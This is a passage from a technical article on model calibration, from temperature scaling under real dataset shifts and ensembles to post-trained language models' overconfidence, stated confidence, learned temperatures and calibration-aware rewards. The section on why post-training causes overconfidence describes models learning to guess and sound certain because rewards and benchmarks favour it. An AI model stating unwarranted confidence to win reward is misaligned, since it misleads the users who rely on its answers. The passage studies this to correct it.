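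Those tests used in-distribution data, and the module also made the models more accurate, raising the vision Transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 59.2% to 63.6%. For shifted data, Liang and colleagues measured how well the models could tell corrupted images from clean ones. This doesn't test calibration, because a model should stay confident about a corrupted image if it still classifies such images correctly.

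### Eight tasks and 420 models

Most of these results come from tests on artificially corrupted data, run by the teams that designed the methods. Roschewitz and colleagues, who had no method of their own to promote, tested existing methods on shifts that occur in practice.

| Dataset | Task | What changes | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | animals | subtypes within each class | 17 |
| Entity30 | objects and animals | subtypes within each class | 30 |
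| iCam | wildlife cameras | location, class frequencies | 182 |
| DomainNet | everyday objects | photographs to other image types | 345 |
| CameLyon | tissue slides | staining | 2 |
| CXR | chest X-rays | scanner, patients, disease frequency | 2 |
| RETINA | diabetic eye disease | scanner, patients, disease frequency | 5 |
| EMBED | breast density | scanner | 4 |

The study trained 420 models with five losses and compared ten post-hoc calibrators. Of these models, 240 started from random weights and used six network designs, including a vision Transformer. The other 180 started from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images.

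Unrelated images made the clearest difference for single models. The researchers used photographs of textures, numbering about 10% of the calibration set. These lowered the calibrators' ECE and Brier scores on shifted data, whichever loss the model was trained with, and they helped with X-rays as well as images of animals.

The calibrators did not differ significantly once they all had the textures. Temperature scaling with textures was at least as good as the energy-based method. This suggests that the energy-based method's earlier advantage came mostly from the unrelated images, and that a higher temperature for every input worked about as well as a separate temperature for each. Density-aware calibration helped a lot on EMBED, made some calibrators worse on CameLyon, and did little on Living17, CXR and Entity30.

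On five of the eight datasets, the better calibration under shift came with worse results on in-distribution data, as the invented example above would lead us to expect. The loss was sometimes substantial. The trade is worthwhile only for a team that expects its data to change.

Models that started from foundation models were better calibrated under shift with every calibrator tested. After a further test, the researchers attributed this to pretraining rather than model size. Textures helped these models too, and temperature scaling with textures gave the best average of in-distribution and shifted calibration on six of the eight datasets.

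The researchers chose the study's 10% figure after looking at results on shifted data, which someone preparing for an unknown shift can't do, and the best amount varied between datasets. They report ECE and the Brier score but not the signed gap, so we can't check directly whether the textures worked by making models underconfident. The CameLyon results may also depend on the type of network used. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* found that much of the fall in performance on that dataset came from batch normalisation, a common component of convolutional networks, and not from the shift itself.

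### Scale before averaging or after?

Roschewitz and colleagues also built ensembles from random sets of three trained models. With every calibrator, these ensembles were better calibrated under shift than single models. Fitting a temperature for each member and then averaging gave a lower ECE on shifted data than averaging first and fitting one temperature for the result. On in-distribution data, averaging first was better on five datasets.

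The signed gap between confidence and accuracy may explain this. Suppose three calibrated members give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, and the third predicts "dog" with 0.6. Their mean confidence is 0.80, but the averaged prediction has a confidence of only 0.73. Averaging also tends to make predictions a little more accurate, so an ensemble of calibrated members is usually underconfident on familiar data. Fitting the temperature after averaging removes that underconfidence, whereas fitting it before averaging leaves it to offset some of the overconfidence caused by a shift in the data.

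Textures did not help ensembles, and often made their calibration worse on shifted data and even more so on in-distribution data. If averaging already lowers confidence enough, a higher temperature would lower it too far. The same happened when the researchers fitted the temperature after averaging, perhaps because members disagree more on shifted images, which lowers the ensemble's confidence again. The study's best results came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, with each model scaled by its own temperature before averaging and no textures used.

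### Bayesian methods on real shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues leave out Bayesian methods and refer readers to *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, which compares them on six datasets with real shifts. Three datasets are for image classification, two are for text classification, and one is for predicting a number from an image. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained models for all but the last. They tested several forms of variational inference, the Laplace approximation on the last layer, Monte Carlo dropout, SNGP, and SWAG, which saves the weights at intervals during training and fits a normal distribution to them. They also built ensembles of Bayesian models.

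Those ensembles generally improved both accuracy and calibration by a significant margin, but ensembling failed in fine-tuning large Transformers for text. For that task, variational inference on the last layer was by far the most accurate method, and methods such as SWAG were the best calibrated.

This seems to conflict with the success of fine-tuned ensembles in the image study. Fine-tuned copies of a single pretrained model may be too similar for averaging to help much. But the image ensembles drew their members at random from classifiers built on several foundation models, so their members probably differed more.

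The two studies don't settle whether Bayesian methods do better than recalibration under real shifts. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* doesn't include temperature scaling among the methods it sets out to compare, and the image study has no Bayesian models. A team choosing between the two approaches would need a test that compares Bayesian models with an ensemble of individually temperature-scaled models on the same shifted data.

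## What carries over to large language models?

Recalibration needs a confidence score to correct and labelled examples to fit on. When a large language model answers in free text, both are often missing. The model assigns probabilities to tokens rather than whole answers, and some providers don't release even those. People also use the model for so many tasks that most of the tasks have no calibration set.

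### The probability of an answer

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. It answers "Canberra" with probability 0.45, "It's Canberra" with 0.25, "The capital is Canberra" with 0.15 and "Sydney" with 0.15. No wording has a probability above 0.45, but the model gives the right answer 85% of the time. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities, because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A ten-token answer with 0.9 for each token has a probability of only 0.35.

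*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) therefore separates next-token calibration, which concerns the probabilities of tokens, from semantic calibration, which concerns whether answers are right. The two differ more when a model reasons in text before answering. Once it has written "so the total must be 42", it gives the token "42" in its answer a probability near 1, however weak the reasoning was.

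On multiple-choice questions, like many of those used to test the Bayesian adapters, the natural measure of confidence is the option probability, a softmax over the logits of the letters A to D. For a free-text answer, one can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and use the probability of the token "true". This measure, called P(True), also requires access to logits.

Stated confidence doesn't. The user asks the model for a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly confident", and the reply is the confidence.

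Measuring agreement among sampled answers doesn't require logits either. The program asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and takes the largest group's share. In the Canberra example, that share would approach 0.85. With only ten samples, though, a share of 0.7 typically varies by about 0.14 by chance, and the program needs a way to decide which answers mean the same thing. Agreement also can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time.

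### What post-training does

Language models first learn to predict the next token in huge amounts of text. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant, usually with example conversations and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. When the reward comes from human preferences, the method is called RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

Early evidence suggested that post-training disturbs calibration in a way that is simple to correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that an RLHF model looked badly miscalibrated, but that a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several tasks. It also warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature can't fix. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 also found that calibration got worse after post-training.

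More recent work confirms both halves of the pattern. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that pretrained models are well calibrated even on open-ended questions, when confidence is measured by the meaning of sampled answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. It tested each tuned model twice, once with a plain prompt and once with the chat format that users normally get.

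| Model | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, tuned with chat format | ECE, pretrained | ECE, tuned with plain prompt | ECE, tuned with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
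| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning raised the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.06 to 0.19, and the chat format raised it to 0.22. (The paper describes its ECE as covering all four options, but these figures look like the ordinary measure for the top answer. A model that was certain of everything and wrong 42% of the time, as Gemma 3 4B was, would have an ECE of 0.42 on its top answers and only 0.21 over all options.)

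The Brier score got worse too, although accuracy rose. That doesn't prove that the tuned models lost information, because nobody fitted a temperature to them. Much of the damage could come from the scale of the logits, as it did in 2022.

### Why it happens

The training objectives explain a good deal of this. Pretraining uses log loss, a proper scoring rule, so a model that gives two continuations 60% and 40% does best when they occur at those rates. A reward for correct answers works differently. Suppose answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with 0.4, and the model gives A with probability $\pi$. Its expected reward is

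$$0.6\,\pi + 0.4\,(1-\pi) = 0.4 + 0.2\,\pi,$$

which keeps rising until $\pi = 1$. The best policy is to answer A every time, and both the option probability and the agreement among samples then approach 100% for an answer that is right 60% of the time. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving far from the original model, which slows the collapse but doesn't remove the incentive.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two more specific explanations. Leng and others found that reward models, which stand in for human judges during RLHF, often give higher scores to confident-sounding responses, whether or not they are right. Xiao and others blame "preference collapse", in which the model learns to ignore alternatives that people liked less, even if they might be correct. Both are compatible with the incentive above.

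Benchmarks also encourage guessing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats an argument by Kalai and others that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, so developers who select models by these scores favor models that guess.

### Asking the model how sure it is

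Asking a model to state its confidence may not be a reliable way around collapsed probabilities. A 2023 study by Tian and others found that RLHF models' stated confidences were better calibrated than their token probabilities, but later results are less encouraging. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models for their confidence in each of four options separately, so only a quarter of the options were correct. With the chat format, the ECE of the stated percentages was between 0.41 and 0.71. At 0.71, a model's average stated confidence must be about 96%, which means it was, on average, nearly certain of each of four contradictory options. The pretrained models did better, but their ECE still ranged from 0.17 to 0.52.

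The same study found that confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. The average stated percentage was 18 points higher when the answer was part of the model's own turn in the conversation than when the identical answer was part of the user's turn. When the model expressed confidence in words, which were then converted to numbers, the difference was 27 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence. This is easy to try, and it reduced ECE. But three of every four options in the test were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence would have helped. It's less clear what the change would do where most of the model's answers are right.

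### A temperature for a task without labels

If logits are available and the task has labelled examples, temperature scaling works much as it does for a classifier. The harder case is a new task with no labels. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, train a small network $\psi$ to predict a task's temperature from its questions alone. The network takes the language model's last hidden vector $h(x)$ for each question and outputs a number, and the temperature is the average over all $N$ questions in the task:

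$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \psi\bigl(h(x_n)\bigr).$$

Training uses labelled questions from other tasks. It adjusts $\psi$ to lower the log loss on each task at the predicted temperature, with a weak penalty for temperatures far from 1. Unlike the multi-domain method described earlier, it doesn't first fit a separate temperature for each task.

Shen and colleagues tested the method by leaving out each MMLU subject in turn and training on the other 56. These are the averages for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat.

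| Temperature | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.260 | 1.760 | 0.191 |
| One value fitted on the other 56 subjects | 0.119 | 1.253 | 0.166 |
| Predicted by Thermometer | 0.078 | 1.220 | 0.162 |
| Fitted on the subject's own test labels | 0.062 | 1.205 | 0.161 |

The last row uses the test answers, so it is only a limit for comparison. A single temperature fitted on other subjects achieved 91% of the possible reduction in log loss, and Thermometer achieved 97%. Most of this model's calibration error was therefore overconfidence common to all subjects, which can be reduced without labels from the new subject. Thermometer also beat a temperature fitted on the new subject when fewer than about thirty labelled questions were available. A version trained on the 7-billion-parameter model improved the calibration of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models.

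Thermometer's advantage over a borrowed temperature was smaller elsewhere. On BIG-bench, a more varied collection of tasks, the difference between the two was within noise for this model. For free-text answers, Shen and colleagues asked the model whether its own answer was correct and scaled the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Across six new datasets, ECE fell from 0.127 to 0.071 with a borrowed temperature and to 0.065 with Thermometer, compared with 0.029 for a temperature fitted on the test labels.

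### A temperature for every token

In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) predict a separate temperature for each token. They argue that only a few tokens in a response contain the facts, so a single temperature fitted on all of them mostly reflects grammar and filler. They add one Transformer layer that computes the temperatures from the model's last hidden vectors, and train this layer on general instructions and answers unrelated to the tests.

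They also change the loss. For a token on which the model's top choice matches the training text, the loss is ordinary log loss with weight $1-\alpha$. For any other token, it pushes the probabilities towards equality over the whole vocabulary $V$:

$$-\frac{\alpha}{|V|}\sum_{k \in V} \log p_k.$$

Each cell below gives the ECE without scaling, with one temperature, and with a temperature per token.

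| Model | MMLU | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.298, 0.270, 0.125 | 0.221, 0.187, 0.069 | 0.507, 0.492, 0.197 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat | 0.141, 0.093, 0.050 | 0.272, 0.269, 0.254 | 0.372, 0.313, 0.165 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | 0.228, 0.175, 0.092 | 0.150, 0.065, 0.061 | 0.484, 0.443, 0.192 |

A single temperature appears to help little here, but Shen and colleagues used one to reduce a similar model's ECE on MMLU from 0.260 to 0.119. The results probably differ because Shen and colleagues fitted their temperature on exam answers, while Xie and colleagues fitted theirs on every token of ordinary conversation.

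The new loss must also account for some of the gain. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.6 lowered the 7-billion-parameter Llama's ECE on MMLU from 0.197 to 0.113, though the highest setting began to hurt on TriviaQA. Like label smoothing, the loss lowers confidence by an amount that someone has to choose, and it isn't a proper scoring rule. Xie and colleagues didn't try the loss with a single temperature, so their results don't show how much the separate temperatures add. On TriviaQA, the 13-billion-parameter model had a worse Brier score with a temperature per token (0.200) than with one temperature (0.185). Shen and colleagues found that one temperature per task was slightly but consistently better than one per question.

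### Using the pretrained model as a guide

Some newer methods calibrate a post-trained model against its pretrained version, which is often better calibrated. The engineer runs both models on unlabelled questions and picks the temperature that brings the post-trained model's confidence closest to the pretrained model's. This makes most sense where the two models give the same answer, because they are then right or wrong together. Where they differ, the pretrained model assigns little probability to the post-trained model's answer, even if post-training has corrected a mistake, and matching that low confidence can make the temperature far too high.

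Earlier methods therefore dropped the questions on which the models disagree. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *SupportCal* that putting back a moderate share of these questions improves calibration, but that the benefit shrinks as the share nears 100%. Their method weights each of these questions according to how much the post-trained model's own pretrained version and other pretrained models support its answer. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also tries to correct drift in the model's internal processing. All these methods require access to the pretrained model, which commercial providers rarely give.

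### Recalibrated judges on new tasks

Stated confidences can be recalibrated like probabilities, by dividing their log-odds by a temperature. A temperature of 2 turns 90% into 75%. The results can be uneven because models tend to state round numbers. If a program treats "100%" as 0.999999, a temperature of 10 turns it into 80% and turns 90% into 55%.

Afrin and Shihab tested whether such a correction still works after a change of task. They used thirteen language models as judges, each stating the probability that another model's answer was correct. The eight tasks included school mathematics, code, summaries and yes-or-no questions, with 40 answers per task. For every ordered pair of tasks, they fitted a correction on 24 answers from the first and tested it on 24 from the second. They repeated part of the study with answers from another model, for a total of 1,176 transfers. The table covers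 the main 448, which used eight small judges with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. It gives the single-outcome Brier score and the share of transfers in which the correction did harm.

| Correction | Mean Brier score | Share made worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | – |
| Temperature, fitted on the old task | 0.267 | 13% |
| Platt scaling, fitted on the old task | 0.362 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on the old task | 0.336 | 33% |
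| Temperature, fitted on all the other tasks | 0.251 | 17% |
| Temperature, fitted on 16 labels from the new task | 0.243 | 9% |
| Platt scaling, fitted on 16 labels from the new task | 0.278 | 12% |

Platt scaling transfers badly to new tasks because its offset is fitted to the old task's accuracy. In a fifth of the fits, the slope was practically zero, so the recalibrated judge gave every answer the same probability. If 90% of the answers were right on the old task and 30% are right on the new one, a constant 0.9 gets a Brier score of 0.57. Temperature scaling has no offset, so it can only move confidences towards or away from 50%.

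Stating 50% for every answer scores 0.25. The raw judges did much worse than that, and the best correction in the table did only slightly better. The temperatures helped mostly by pushing the judges' confidence toward 50%.

Among the stronger judges, four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had a raw score of 0.299. Platt scaling from the old task raised it to 0.317, and Platt scaling with 16 new labels lowered it to 0.181. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one frontier model, the same three figures were 0.232, 0.284 and 0.180. A borrowed correction can do more harm to a judge that is already reasonably calibrated, though one frontier judge is limited evidence. Some of the benefit of new labels may also come from learning how often answers to the new task are right, which doesn't require judging any individual answer.

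Afrin and Shihab found no substitute for the new labels. Reweighting the old examples had no effect because the texts of different tasks hardly overlapped. The difference in accuracy between two tasks was also a poor predictor of the harm from Platt scaling. The correlation was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. A judge can be equally accurate on two tasks, yet be perfectly calibrated on one and tend to be more confident when it is wrong than when it is right on the other.

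### Rewarding honest confidence

If rewards cause the problem, a different reward might prevent it. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) makes calibration part of supervised fine-tuning for a similar reason. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, change the reward in reinforcement learning. Their model reasons, answers, and then states a confidence $q$. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

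$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward works out as

$$E[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero only when the model's stated confidence equals its true chance of being right. The first term grows with $p$, so the model should still give its best answer.

The Brier score matters here because log loss would break the second incentive. A model that had a 50% chance of being right and stated that confidence would get an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could get 0 by writing nonsense and stating zero confidence, so nonsense would earn more whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded proper scores, suitably scaled, avoid this problem.

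They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, whose answers require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the needed paragraphs to create real uncertainty. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets, including trivia, mathematics and science. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Training reward and source of confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks | Brier score, new tasks |
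|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training, stated | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Correctness only, stated | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, answer tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness only, separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Correctness and calibration, stated | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

With the ordinary reward, the model was right 63% of the time on HotpotQA and had an ECE of 0.37, so it must have stated nearly 100% confidence every time. Recalibration could only replace 100% with 63%, which is mean replacement again and wouldn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The calibration reward produced confidences that do distinguish them, and accuracy fell only slightly, to 62.1%.

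Recalibration could have improved the answer-token probabilities, though. They were far too high, but they separated right answers from wrong ones on HotpotQA better than any other confidence measure in the table. Temperature scaling might have brought them close to the new method there, but Damani and colleagues didn't try it.

The case for the calibration reward is stronger on new tasks. Its AUROC there was clearly the highest, and its Brier score was the only one in the table below 0.25, the score from always stating 50%. But its ECE was still large, at 0.21, and the model's confidences in contradictory answers to the same question added up to more than 100%.

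In a second experiment, the reward lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics problems and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other subjects. Separate classifiers did as well on mathematics and nearly as well on the other subjects, but they require a second large model.

Most of the benefit came from the reward itself. When Damani and colleagues had the trained model skip its written analysis of its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the ordinary model to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

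### Guessing is not the same as miscalibration

Users of commercial models usually see no confidence at all, only an answer or an admission of ignorance. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge by an independent benchmarking firm, measures how often models choose the answer when they should have chosen the admission. Its "hallucination rate" is

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}.$$

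In autumn 2026 the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The test also gives a net score, which adds a point for each right answer, subtracts a point for each wrong one, and gives nothing for declining. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but a net score of 46. This implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong and that it guessed on roughly 69% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54. Together with its 11% rate, this implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong.

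The rate can change quickly from one model to the next, even when knowledge hardly changes. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which was only modestly more accurate.

The rate depends on both a threshold and the model's confidence. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has 0.95 confidence on each of 60 questions and 0.30 on each of another 40.

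| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 69 | 31 | 0 | 100% | 38 |
| Answer only above 0.5 | 57 | 3 | 40 | 7% | 54 |

Both rows have the same confidences and the same calibration, and differ only in how readily the model answers. Answering raises the expected net score when the chance of being right is above 50%, so the second policy is better under that score. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the first policy is better. As with selective prediction in a classifier, the right threshold depends on how much a mistake harms the user.

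A low rate doesn't imply good calibration either. A model that declines every question that is hard for it, and states 100% confidence in its other answers, would have a low rate but be overconfident in every answer that could be wrong. To measure calibration, a tester would need to collect a confidence with each answer, including answers to questions the model would otherwise decline.
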